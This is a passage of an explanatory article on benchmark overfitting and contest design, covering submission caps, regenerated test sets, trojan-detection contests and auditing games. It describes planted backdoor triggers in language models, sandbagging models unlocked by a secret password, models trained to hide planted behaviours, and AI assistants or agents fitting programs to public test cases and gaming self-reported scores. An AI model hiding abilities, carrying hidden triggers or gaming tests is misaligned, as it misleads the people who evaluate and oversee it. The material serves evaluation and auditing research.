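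Dwork and colleagues proposed another method in 2015, the reusable holdout. The server scores a submission on data the entrant already has, then on the hidden data. If the two scores differ by no more than a threshold, it returns the first, which the entrant could have calculated anyway. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the host needs new data.

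MIB already has the two test sets this method needs. The method would suit the arithmetic task, where the public and private examples probably come from the same population. It would work less well for the names task, where new names and templates could cause large gaps between public and private scores even without overfitting, and so quickly use up the budget.

Rounding scores is easier but gives weaker protection, because it doesn't stop the majority-vote attack. It does discourage entrants from chasing differences too small to matter. Rounding CMD to the nearest 0.05 would tie most of the leading methods on the names task, which may be fair, since nobody has published margins of error for their scores.

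Delaying the scores limits how often entrants can adapt. If MIB released results every three months, an entrant's 26 submissions in a quarter couldn't depend on one another's scores. There would be four rounds of feedback a year instead of as many as 104. Blum and Hardt describe an algorithm whose error is of the order of √(r log k / n) for k submissions over r rounds, scored on n examples. With a constant of 1, 104 submissions and 1,000 examples, this gives 14 points for four rounds and 69 for 104. However, a researcher with a paper deadline might have to wait three months to find out that a file was wrong.

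### Evidence that overfitting is rare

Sceptics of submission caps can point to years of experience with reused test sets. In most of the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied, public leaderboard scores stayed close to the final ones.

This is good evidence that ordinary entrants rarely overfit badly under Kaggle's rules. It is weaker evidence against caps, because Kaggle limited how often people could submit. Entrants also knew that the final ranking would use other data, so they had a reason not to overfit to the public score.

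The results on image recognition don't have this problem. Anyone could download the answers to CIFAR-10's test set and to the ImageNet validation images that researchers usually reported results on, so there was no cap on how often they could test their models. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. But improvements on the old images largely carried over to the new ones, as Bertran and colleagues note.

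Scores probably dropped because the new images were somewhat harder. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned models should have lost their lead, but they mostly kept it. For anyone who uses a benchmark to choose between methods, a stable ranking matters more than the exact scores.

One exception is a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team's public results have a sharp peak that is absent from its private results, as would be expected from adaptive overfitting.

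But a gap between public and final scores can have other causes. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the M5 Forecasting contest as a classic case of a drastic shift between the two leaderboards. Entrants predicted shop sales, and the two leaderboards covered different weeks, so a method could do worse in the final weeks simply because customers behaved differently.

The reassuring studies also used large test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand examples, while MIB's private sets have between 50 and 1,188. Sampling error with 50 examples is about 14 times as large as with 10,000. A one-point improvement can be real progress on ImageNet, but it is impossible on a 50-question test, where each question is worth two points.

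MIB has only four teams submitting, and they can't learn much about the private test set from two submissions a week. A circuit also gives them little control over results on individual prompts. For the tasks with around a thousand private examples, overfitting through scores is probably a minor problem at present, with or without the cap. The 50-question MCQA set is more vulnerable to it, but adding questions would help more than lowering the cap.

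### AI agents as entrants

AI agents could change this by making it easy to try thousands of versions. The evidence so far suggests that the number of attempts matters less than what the agent can see. Bertran and colleagues saw heavy overfitting only in the experiment that gave agents the validation examples themselves.

Agents do less well when they run their own validation. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning research, discusses results from MLE-bench, which enters agents in past Kaggle contests. Each agent develops many models and submits the one with the best validation score. In earlier experiments by Toledo and colleagues, the share of contests in which agents won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the final model was chosen by its test score instead.

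That figure probably overstates the harm from overfitting. Picking the model with the best test score also benefits from luck on the test set, which no honest selection method could do. Some of the difference comes from bugs that inflate validation scores, and some from agents gaming their self-reported scores. Submission caps don't address self-reported scores, but hosted scoring does, because the server calculates the scores.

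AI agents may also increase the number of entrants. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an eight-week contest to train the best small language model within strict limits on size and training time. More than 1,000 participants made over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using AI agents. The organisers at times received hundreds of submissions a day and built an AI system to flag those that needed human review.

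That is only about two submissions per participant, on average, in eight weeks. MIB's cap would have allowed 16 each, or 16,000 in total, so it would barely have reduced the volume. Many entries were small changes to the current leaders, so participants were jointly trying to improve the same few models. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and built on it. OpenAI doesn't report how much the entries overfitted, but a limit on each user can't prevent this kind of shared adaptation.

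An agent looking for circuits has less reason to use MIB's server repeatedly, because it can test thousands of versions on the public data and submit only the best. This could easily overfit the public test set, but the private score would still be a fair check as long as the agent submits only a few times.

### The cost to honest entrants

Caps inconvenience people who have no intention of gaming the test. On DrivenData's forum, Motoki asked why a contest allowed only three submissions in seven days. Another entrant guessed that the organisers were short of computing power. Someone later explained that the limit was there to prevent overfitting and that entrants could run the same software on their own machines as often as they liked. Caps often serve both to save computing power and to prevent overfitting. Hugging Face asked the developer who had reached the limit to wait a few days "so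 that everybody can enjoy using the leaderboard".

Local testing catches many mistakes, but not those caused by differences between the entrant's machine and the server. Some contests count failed runs against the limit, so an entrant can lose a day's attempts to a missing software package. Others give failures a separate allowance, such as ten failed runs a day alongside one successful submission. MIB's format checks catch some faults, but a featurizer can have the right format and still intervene at the wrong position in the text. Its author might discover this only from a very low score.

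Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that caps and rounding also make it harder to improve a method. A researcher who wants to know which of 20 design choices matter would need ten weeks to test them all on MIB's private set. They'll instead use the public test set, where the same tests take an afternoon, and may then see no reason to submit. The papers that report their own MIB scores suggest that some researchers already work this way.

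MIB could reduce these drawbacks without revealing any more of the private set. For instance, the server could allow unlimited submissions on the public test set, using the same code and machines as for the private one. Entrants would then find most technical faults before using up an attempt. The maintainers would have to pay for the extra computing time, which may be the harder limit for an academic benchmark with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

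## Test cases created after submissions close

A submission cap only slows the leakage of information from a hidden test set. Organisers can also decide the result with a final re-evaluation. After the deadline, they rescore a few chosen submissions on data that played no part in earlier scores, so nobody has had feedback from it.

If organisers create the test cases after submissions close, no one can leak them while the contest is open. MIB's withheld split, by contrast, exists throughout, and every private score depends on it. The second part of a Kaggle test set gives no feedback during the contest, but it exists from the start, so someone could leak it. Stanford AIMS planned to run its final scoring pass on recorded answers that already existed.

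The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge (2026) used test cases created after submissions closed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, ran it with AIcrowd. This ARC is unrelated to the ARC science questions in MIB.

### The estimation task

Entrants write a program that receives a neural network's weights and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer when the inputs are random. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, a simple design in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. In symbols,

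h⁽⁰⁾ = X and h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where X is a list of independent standard normal numbers, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights of layer l, and ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The organisers draw the weights at random too, with variance 2/n in a network n neurons wide.

In the first layer, a neuron's weighted sum has a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that depends only on its weights, so its average output is exactly σ/√(2π). A typical neuron has σ ≈ 1.41 and an average output of about 0.56. From the second layer on, the inputs are no longer normal or independent, and there is no such formula. A program can approximate these averages, but its errors build up from layer to layer.

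The obvious alternative is black-box sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results, but the compute budget limits the number of runs. In Phase 1 of the contest, one run took about 4.2 million arithmetic operations and the budget was 272 billion, enough for about 65,000 runs. The organisers' reference answers came from a billion runs per network, about 15,000 times as many, which is consistent with the ratio in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

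The score is the mean squared error against the reference, multiplied by the share of the budget used. Lower scores are better. According to AIcrowd, the multiplier has a minimum so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little of the budget. Plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ on the public networks in Phase 1.

### Why the organisers started with random networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that the centre eventually wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Testing the system on many inputs may not reveal this, because a capable system might recognise the tests and a rare failure might never come up. If a failure occurs on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

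A white-box method uses the network's internals, so in principle it could estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has observed. Winer (2026) describes the hoped-for procedure in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

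Nobody can yet do this well for trained networks, even tiny ones. The centre is betting that researchers can first learn to analyse random networks and then adapt the methods to each step of training. Its methods already beat sampling on wide random networks, but they fail as the number of layers grows.

This is a narrower kind of understanding than what MIB tests. Entrants only have to calculate a fact about the network from its weights, not identify a circuit or say what any neuron does. The advantage is that the fact has a correct value, unlike a circuit for the names task.

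### Many public scores, but only two entries count

Phase 1 opened on 18 June 2026. Each team could submit 50 times a day, which is 175 times MIB's rate. Every submission ran on 50 public and 50 private networks, and the public leaderboard used only the public networks.

None of those scores counted towards a prize. Each team could choose up to two submissions for AIcrowd to rerun on new networks, generated from private seeds that neither phase had used. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same network. If a team didn't choose, AIcrowd would take its two best entries on the public leaderboard.

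Under these rules, a team could learn everything about the original 100 networks without gaining an advantage in the final. The number of earlier attempts also hardly matters. Suppose the better of a team's two final scores counts, and entries are equally good and independent. Luck then raises that score by about 0.6 standard errors, compared with about 1.9 for the best of the 22 submissions that MIB's 2025 contest allowed.

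Phase 2 changed the networks and cut the daily cap, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 32 layers of 256 neurons | 16 layers of 1,024 neurons |
| Operations allowed per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.20 × 10¹² |
| Time limit per network | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Submissions per team per day | 50 | 10 |
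| Computation outside the official counter | Charged to the budget | Prohibited |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

AIcrowd doesn't give a reason for the lower cap, but limiting computing time is a plausible one. At 60 seconds for each of 100 networks, 50 submissions could take 83 hours on one machine.

Fresh networks guard against gains that depend on the particular test cases. Many Phase 1 entries randomly rotated a fixed set of evenly spread inputs, then ran each network on them. One participant found that the error on a single network could vary by a factor of three to five depending on the rotation, and that the best rotations on one half of the data weren't the best on the other. A team with 50 submissions a day could keep a rotation that happened to suit the public networks. Another participant tuned a threshold for ignoring neurons that contribute little, and found that some apparent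 improvements reversed on 24 new networks. Both findings appear in the August update to jamesrahenry's survey of the contest, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026).

### A suspicious entry

In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner (2026) asked whether the public networks would count in the final evaluation and, if so, whether entrants could overfit to them. The participant gave the example of a submission that had used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones.

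A legitimate program can use more computation on some networks than others, for instance because it skips neurons that never activate, but the amount should then vary on the private networks too. A program that detected the public networks and handled them differently could produce the observed pattern, though the pattern alone doesn't prove this happened.

Without commenting on the entry, the organisers replied that they used the private half to check for overfitting and that only the re-evaluation on new networks would decide the prizes. Entrants who deliberately optimised for the public leaderboard should therefore expect to do worse in the final.

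AI assistants can also overfit without their users intending it. The contest encouraged entrants to use language models, and jamesrahenry's update describes how GPT-5.5 fitted one team's program to the public test cases. A second language model found the problem during an audit, and the team then banned the practice that had allowed it.

The organisers also planned to choose the number of new networks after seeing how close the leading entries were. Suppose two entries differ by an average of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 30 points across networks. With 50 networks, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes (1.96 × 30 / 2)² ≈ 860 networks, which the organisers can easily generate.

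### An unusually easy leaderboard

Public and final scores can also differ because one set of networks is harder than the other. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the original version of jamesrahenry's survey, reports that the participant keenanpepper compared the 50 leaderboard networks with the much larger, publicly downloadable set. Of 20,000 random samples of 50 networks from the larger set, only 0.19% had an average error as low as the leaderboard's. The hardest networks, which accounted for about 36% of the larger set's total error, seemed to be missing from the leaderboard.

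Phase 2 didn't have the problem of an unusually easy leaderboard set. In a follow-up thread, *"Unusually easy leaderboard set" effect is gone* (2026), a participant found that 14.8% of random samples were at least as easy as the new leaderboard set, so the new set could well be an ordinary random draw.

The thread's explanation is that random variation compounds over 32 layers and makes a few networks extremely hard. One method's error on the hardest downloadable network was 16.7 times its median error in Phase 1, but only 1.9 times in Phase 2, which used 16 layers. The participant also suspected that the organisers had left out networks whose reference answers were too uncertain. Such a filter would have removed many of the hardest networks in Phase 1 but almost none in Phase 2.

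The organisers promised to draw the new networks for the Phase 1 final from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If there was a filter and it is still in place, the final set should be about as easy as the leaderboard, but if it has been removed, everyone's error could rise even if nobody overfitted. The follow-up thread mentions a method whose error was 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ on the Phase 1 leaderboard and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, almost 40% higher, on the downloadable networks.

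### New data cannot repair the score

The contest measures accuracy for a given amount of computation, so it relies on a program that counts arithmetic operations. At launch, the Alignment Research Center warned that this counter was "definitely hackable" and made entrants responsible for not exploiting it. New test networks don't solve this problem, because if the counter fails to count some of an entry's operations, it will probably fail to count them on the new networks too.

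In Phase 1, a participant, mliston, disclosed an accounting error that roughly doubled the budget available to a program. mliston's best public score, which ranked 11th, depended on the error, so mliston declared it invalid and didn't choose it for the final. Another participant had already audited the counter's standard operations and found no problems.

Two other entries had led the public leaderboard with scores of about 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The next best was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than ten times worse than either. A final public rescore in August removed both leaders and left nearly all the other scores unchanged. In jamesrahenry's words, the leaders were "removed, not explained", so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a counting error, overfitting or something else.

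For Phase 2, AIcrowd required entrants to do all their computation through the counter. It also added automated code checks, with human review of anything the checks couldn't settle. Participants kept finding faults, and before the October deadline one listed 15 reports of possible accounting errors. AIcrowd promised to correct some of the faults and rescore the affected entries before teams chose their finalists. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), the final would use a single fixed version of the counter.

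Even with a perfect counter, the score wouldn't show whether an entry used the kind of method the organisers hoped for. They expected the best programs to be "mechanistic", meaning they would avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling.

Two entries from one team show the difference. The first ran each network on 66,048 carefully spread inputs and scored 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, about seven times better than plain sampling. It also corrected the result with a mathematical approximation of the network's early layers, which reduced its error by about 18%. The second relied on mechanistic estimation and scored 16.5 × 10⁻⁷, worse than plain sampling.

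The organisers responded by making the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, which should favour mechanistic methods. They had also set aside money for a prize that doesn't depend on score alone. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, this prize goes to the method that the centre thinks adds most to the understanding of these networks. The centre says it is less interested in heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

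A purely numerical test for mechanistic methods would be more convenient, and the centre spent about a person-year on a conjecture that might have provided one. The conjecture was that some mechanistic method can always beat random sampling by a certain margin. If it were true, researchers might have found mechanistic methods just by searching for any method that achieved the margin. But Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. They add that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly, often achieve the margin without being mechanistic.

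### The missing final scores

When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still running the Phase 1 re-evaluation. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and according to a participant's forum post, the winners were to be announced on 15 November. As of early December, neither organiser appears to have published final scores for either phase, so the difference between the public and final scores is unknown.

The organisers have promised a report with the final leaderboard and planned a workshop at NeurIPS on 11 and 12 December. Changes in rank will be better evidence of overfitting than a general rise in error, as they were with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

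### Waiting for new problems

The K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write software, also created its test after the deadline. Its tasks come from GitHub, where developers report and fix bugs. The founder, Konwinski, announced in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams had entered the first round and that the organisers would begin collecting the test set. They allowed no submissions while they collected it. Konwinski offered $1 million to the first open-source system to score above 90%.

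The main concern here is contamination, since a model may have trained on public code that includes the fix for an old bug. Testing only on bugs reported after the submission deadline prevents this. The organisers don't have to keep the test secret before the deadline, because they don't know it yet either.

However, the organisers have to wait for suitable bugs to appear, and they can't control how hard those bugs are. If scores fall from one round to the next, the systems may be worse or the bugs may be harder. The White-Box organisers, by contrast, can produce another thousand networks from the same distribution whenever they like.

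Grading can be an even bigger obstacle. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on mathematics research problems and uses a new batch each time. For its October batch of ten problems, 30 experts met for two days to grade the solutions from five systems. Repeating this with a thousand new problems to separate two close competitors would be infeasible.

### What regeneration requires

To regenerate a test, organisers need a known distribution from which to draw new cases and a way to compute accurate reference answers quickly. The White-Box challenge has both. A short formula defines the distribution of the network weights. Each reference answer requires a billion runs of a small network, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations in Phase 1, which would take about seven minutes on a processor that performs 10¹³ operations a second. Participants estimated the squared error of these answers to be between 0.6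 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, hundreds of times smaller than the errors of most good entries.

Unlike a permanent withheld split, a regenerated one can also be made public once the final scores are out, because the next final will use different seeds. The organisers can publish the old seeds, and anyone can recreate the networks and check the results.

But entrants can also use a known distribution to train a predictor. AIcrowd gives them software that generates new networks and reference answers, so they can train on as many examples as their resources allow. Testing on new networks from the same distribution won't reveal that an entrant did this, because the predictor has fitted the distribution instead of particular cases. In Phase 1, keenanpepper trained a predictor on 499,000 networks, but it scored about three times worse than plain sampling.

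### Which of MIB's tasks could use new data

MIB's reference answers for circuits come from running the full model on each new prompt, which takes little effort. The main question is whether the maintainers can write suitable prompts.

Arithmetic is the easiest case, since a short program can generate new pairs of sums. The individual sums would rarely be new, because the public training examples outnumber the possible additions, but the maintainers could still score the finalists on 10,000 new pairs instead of 1,000. For a featurizer with 90% accuracy, that would reduce the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to 0.6. The multiple-choice questions about coloured objects are nearly as easy to generate, and new ones would help more there because the private set is small.

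New test cases for the names task are also easy to create if the maintainers reuse their private templates. Writing new templates would take some work, and only names that are single tokens can be used, which limits how many are available. The maintainers could generate several test sets from the same names and templates before they needed new ones.

The RAVEL questions are harder to renew. A program can reword a question about a city's country or language, but there are only so many well-known cities, and the facts about them don't change.

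People wrote the ARC science questions for school tests rather than generating them from a formula, and MIB appears to use the whole published test set already. A language model could write similar questions, but someone would have to check the answers, and the new questions might be easier or harder than the old ones. The maintainers could still compare methods fairly by running them all on the new questions, but they couldn't compare the new scores with earlier ones.

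MIB's leaderboard has no closing date, so the maintainers would have to set one, perhaps once a year. They would also need to save a copy of each entry then, because entrants submit a link to files they can later change. Rerunning the baselines at the same time would make their scores comparable with those of the entries.

New prompts for MIB would still test circuits and featurizers in the same four language models, whereas each test case in the White-Box challenge is a new network. To test entrants on new networks too, MIB's maintainers would have to collect circuit-finding programs and run them on models the entrants had never seen.

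## Contests in which the hidden thing is the explanation itself

Organisers can also publish the network and every test input, and hide only the correct explanation. To do this, they must know the correct explanation independently of the methods they are testing, but for most networks nobody has such a ground truth.

### Where a correct explanation can come from

The most reliable way to get a known explanation is to deliberately train a behaviour or algorithm into a network, because its makers then know what a good method should find. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* points out that nobody has this knowledge about naturally arising bugs.

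Earlier research can also supply a reference explanation, such as Wang and colleagues' circuit for the names task. A benchmark could score new circuits by their overlap with it. But that circuit is imperfect, so a method that found a better one would score lower. It is also already published, so a benchmark couldn't keep it hidden.

When the correct explanation is unknown, a benchmark can only use a causal score based on interventions, such as faithfulness. MIB mostly works this way. In its causal variable track, the hypotheses come largely from earlier research, but the scorer still tests them by intervention. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not contain these variables in exactly the hypothesized form.

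### MIB's one known circuit

MIB's exception is a small transformer with six layers and four attention heads per layer. Mueller and colleagues trained it to do the names task with a known circuit, closely following *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 such models. *InterpBench* trained each model until it passed two checks on all the validation data. Swapping activations inside the circuit had to change the output as the planted algorithm predicts, and swapping activations outside it had to leave the output unchanged.

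For this model, MIB reports the edge AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in Whitehill's example, with the known circuit's connections as the positive examples. Suppose a method gives the circuit's two connections scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives three other connections 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one circuit connection and one other connection, and the circuit connection scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6 = 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores should get about 0.5. Unlike faithfulness, this measure penalises a method for every circuit connection it ranks below a connection outside the circuit, even if the other circuit connections are enough to reproduce the model's answers.

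The best baseline, a version of edge attribution patching, scored 0.81. EActP, which patches each connection directly, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 that random scores got. Yet EActP had the best CMD of any baseline on the names task in GPT-2 small. This might mean that a method can get a good causal score with the wrong circuit, but the two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran EActP on too few examples.

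Hiding the test prompts does not protect the AUROC, because the scorer only compares a list of connections with the known circuit. An entrant who knows the circuit can get a perfect result without any method by giving its connections a score of 1 and all others 0. InterpBench's circuits are public, and MIB's model implements a simplified version of one of them, so an entrant could probably work out the circuit. Mueller and colleagues leave this model out of their tables of private-test scores. Its circuit is still useful for debugging a method, but for a real test the maintainers could train another model and keep its circuit secret. The existing model's final training run took 70 hours on one GPU.

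### Casper's hidden labelling functions

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small networks trained on labels from secret functions. Entrants had to recover each function's pseudocode from the network. Casper, who judged the entries, wanted a test on problems that interpretability researchers hadn't picked themselves.

One network labeled images of handwritten digits as 1 or 0. The secret function compared each image with one particular image and gave the label 1 if the two were very similar or very different, and 0 otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the function and showed how the network detected both extremes. Casper had released the comparison image as a hint and later regretted it, because one person found the function just by playing with the model.

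The other network, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but didn't find the labeling function, and argued that recovering it from the network wasn't feasible. The transformer seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs instead of learning the function's steps. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepted this solution "with an asterisk", although the original task was to find the function's pseudocode.

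Part of that pseudocode was impossible to recover. One step adds 5.5 to a running total that is always a whole number at that point, and the label depends only on whether the final total is negative. Any number from 5 up to but not including 6 would produce the same labels. The network learned only from the labels, so nothing in it can show that the pseudocode used 5.5.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

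A trojan is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe a 2022 contest on CodaLab for which the organisers trained 8,000 image classifiers. In three of the tracks, entrants had to uncover different facts about 1,000 test networks:

| What entrants had to find | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
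|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a network has a trojan | AUROC (50 is guessing) | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Which class the trojan makes it output | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Where the trigger patch is, and its shape | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover. The best teams could tell almost perfectly whether a network had a trojan, but they located its trigger only roughly.

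CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) lists a cap of five submissions a day during development and five in total for the final test. CodaLab could limit only individual participants, so in *Trojan Detection Challenge* the organiser mmazeika (2022) told entrants that the organisers would count each team's submissions by hand. The organisers also hid the test scores during the final phase, so teams couldn't adapt to them. But they ranked each team by its best submission, and the best of five equally good, independent entries would score about 1.2 standard errors too high on average.

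The 2023 contest moved to language models. Each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). In one example, a sentence about investing in Magic Leap makes the model output a terminal command that tampers with a system file. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find those for the other 80. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one.

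Development ran from 26 July to 1 November with five submissions a day, according to CodaLab (2023), so an entrant could make about 490. None of them counted towards the result. For the final phase, *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023) announced new models with new triggers and targets, and gave teams five days and five submissions. This time the server returned a score for each submission, and only the last one counted, so a team could compare four versions and resubmit the best as its fifth.

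The organisers averaged two measures. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares the text that a submitted trigger produces with the target text. Recall compares the submitted triggers with the planted ones by counting shared sequences of words. Maloyan and colleagues report these results:

| Method | REASR: does the trigger work? | Recall: does it resemble a planted one? |
|---|---|---|
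| UAT (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.131 |
| GBDA (baseline) | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG (winning team) | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that nobody found the planted triggers. The team's own triggers worked almost perfectly, but they were no closer to the planted ones than would be expected by chance, since random sentences written in the style of the published triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. The leading teams all had a REASR (the rate at which their triggers worked) close to 1, so small and probably accidental differences in recall could affect their ranking.

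### Four secret triggers in an image classifier

In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) planted 16 trojans in one image classifier. They published the triggers of 12 and asked entrants for pictures or captions that would help paid online workers pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had reached 49%, and one entry beat it. But entrants could have tuned their methods to these 12 triggers, since they were public.

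The other four triggers were secret. Entrants knew only which class each one made the network output: lawn mower, drum, coho salmon or punching bag. They could use any method to identify the triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five teams found all four, two found three and one found only the spoon.

Four targets are too few to rank the methods with any confidence. The 95% Wilson interval is 30% to 95% for a method that finds three of four triggers and 51% to 100% for one that finds all four.

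### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team looks for it. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds played with pairs of models, only one of which had the unwanted behaviour. In one round, a small red triangle made an image classifier label any picture as a truck. The searching team's best technique picked the compromised model in 82% of pairs without a hint. When a hint led the team to concentrate on trucks, the technique picked the compromised model in every pair but still couldn't reconstruct the triangle.

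*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run largely by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The planting team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were decoys with odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the searching team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to each decoy. A referee also had to rate the team's evidence at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

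After 160 person-hours, the searching team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three decoys as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it identified the missed sandbagger but still misclassified the decoys, finishing with two of five correct. One searching team and five models are too few to estimate reliably how often such methods work.

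Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which gives the model many varied openings of text to continue. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

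### When a correct answer differs from the secret

Hiding an explanation, unlike hiding test prompts, can leave an entrant who is right about the model with no credit. The organisers mark entries by how closely they match one description of what was planted, but other descriptions may fit the network just as well, and the network may contain nothing to show which one its makers had in mind. In that case, better methods won't necessarily match the organisers' description more closely.

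The trojan results leave little doubt that several answers can fit. The winning team in 2023 found triggers that worked for almost every target, but they weren't the planted ones. The image contest may have had a milder case of the same problem. One team guessed that boxing gloves were the trigger for "punching bag", but the planted trigger was a potted plant. Photographs of punching bags often include boxing gloves, so gloves may well push the network towards that class too.

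It is less certain whether the network shows which trigger its makers chose. If training had made the planted triggers special, small changes to them should make them work less well. Straznickas and colleagues tested this in the smaller language model by starting an automatic search from known planted triggers. For about two-thirds of them, the search found a nearby string that made the target text more likely. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other measures, and none picked out the planted triggers.

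These tests don't rule out a better method. Straznickas and colleagues think tools for studying the model's mechanisms might help. One clue they found but couldn't explain is that starting from a planted trigger for one target often made it much faster to find a working trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes in one to three steps.

The level of detail in the secret also affects how hard it is to recover. Entrants in the image contest got 15 of 20 guesses right when the answer was an everyday object, but nobody in the language-model contest recovered the exact sentences. That detail can still be useful, because a security team trying to block an attack needs the trigger that the attacker will use, and a different string with the same effect may not help.

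### Ways to mark more than one answer as correct

Organisers can score a trigger by its effect on the model, so that any working trigger gets full marks. But entrants who have the model can check this themselves, so the organisers no longer need to keep a secret. The score may also be a poor measure of how well entrants understand the model. Maloyan and colleagues report that most participants in 2023 reached a REASR close to 100%, and that even simple trial-and-error search, without looking inside the model, could find working triggers.

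Taylor and colleagues used an effect as the ground truth, counting a model as a sandbagger only if a password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points. The password was kept secret from the searching team, so only the planting team could demonstrate the effect.

Human judges can recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated, as Casper did with the transformer. But the result then depends on the judge, and a stricter one could reasonably have rejected that solution. Human judging also takes time, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to judge thousands of runs. Their automated judge needs a description of the planted behaviour, so an agent gets no credit for finding a real quirk left over from the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues list such quirks as a complication for deciding who has won.

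A third option is to accept any answer from a set. Casper and colleagues counted "wooden spoon" as a spoon and "flowerpot" as a potted plant. This is easy with everyday objects, but for a circuit the organisers would have to decide in advance which extra or missing connections still count as the same explanation.

Organisers can also try to train the alternatives out of the model. InterpBench's developers did this by making sure components outside the planted circuit had no effect on the output. The 2023 trojan organisers used extra training to make unplanted triggers harder to find. Straznickas and colleagues report that the share of planted triggers that were the best in their neighbourhood rose from 5.5% in the development model to about 33% in the final one, so most still had better alternatives nearby.

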